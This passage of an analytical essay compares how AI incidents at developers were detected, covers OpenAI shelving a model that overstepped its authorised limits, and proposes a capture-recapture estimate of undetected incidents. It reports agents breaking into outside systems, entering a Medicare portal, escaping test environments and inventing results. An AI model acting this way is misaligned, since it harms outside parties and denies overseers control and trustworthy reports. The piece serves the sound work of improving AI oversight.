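| Incident | Who noticed first | Relation to the developer | Delay | What made the developer act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
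| Hugging Face | An OpenAI team saw early signs; Hugging Face found the break-in | Colleagues; then the victim | About eight weeks from the early signs to the link with Hugging Face | An internal alert, then evidence shared with the victim |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI's security team | Colleagues | About eight weeks to record it, four more to report it | A search of old records after Hugging Face |
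| Anthropic's evaluations | Anthropic, by its own account | Colleagues | Up to about four months before disclosure | Unclear, possibly OpenAI's disclosure |
| Gemini | Not stated by bzh.life | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

No regulator, rival or outside evaluator was the first to notice any of the three better-documented cases. This isn't surprising, because the logs were inside the developers, and it means that outsiders can't replace good internal monitoring. But the table also gives a reason not to leave everything to insiders. Colleagues at OpenAI noticed the early signs about eight weeks before the company stopped the tests. By then, an outside company had suffered a break-in and the police were involved. The Medicare case came to light only because OpenAI went looking after that public embarrassment.

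### A release that OpenAI stopped

Internal checks can also work before a model causes harm. On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

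This is the clearest case here of a developer's own tests leading it to give up a product. A rival or METR could have published the same results without being able to stop the launch. But OpenAI may not make the same decision every time. It decided two months after the Hugging Face breach and within days of the Australian government's complaints, when releasing a model known to overstep its limits would have been unusually hard to defend. The same results without a recent breach or government complaints, and with a competitor about to launch, would be a better test of the company's hierarchy.

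Delaying a release also does not prevent harm from models while they are being trained, tested or used internally. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, and the agent that got into the Medicare portal was an internal one without the safeguards of public models. A committee that meets before each launch would not have reviewed either. For such cases, a developer needs someone who can see training runs and tests and has the authority to stop them at any hour.

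### Estimating what nobody caught

These incidents are known because somebody noticed them and a company or a government then disclosed them. A developer that monitors carefully and publishes everything will therefore look worse than one that does neither. OpenAI's list of failures may be long partly because the company searched old records covering billions of runs. Four cases are not enough to show that Google's models behave better than OpenAI's.

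METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 gives a somewhat broader count. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a good deal of private information. The Decoder reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for instance by escaping a test environment or inventing results. The total still excludes any incidents that neither the companies nor METR found.

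Ecologists have a way to estimate how many animals they haven't seen, and developers could borrow it. Suppose a company searches its logs and finds 40 incidents. Outside evaluators search the same logs separately, without seeing the company's list, and find 30, of which 20 are on it. The outsiders found half of the company's incidents, so if the two searches were independent, they probably found about half of all incidents. That puts the total at about 60. The two lists contain 50 different incidents between them, which leaves about ten that nobody has found. (These numbers are invented.)

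The estimate is too low if both searches tend to miss the same incidents, and at present they probably would. Developers and outside investigators both rely on AI models, sometimes the same ones, to read logs that are too long for people to read. The evaluators would get a better estimate by using another company's model and having people read a random sample of the logs in full.
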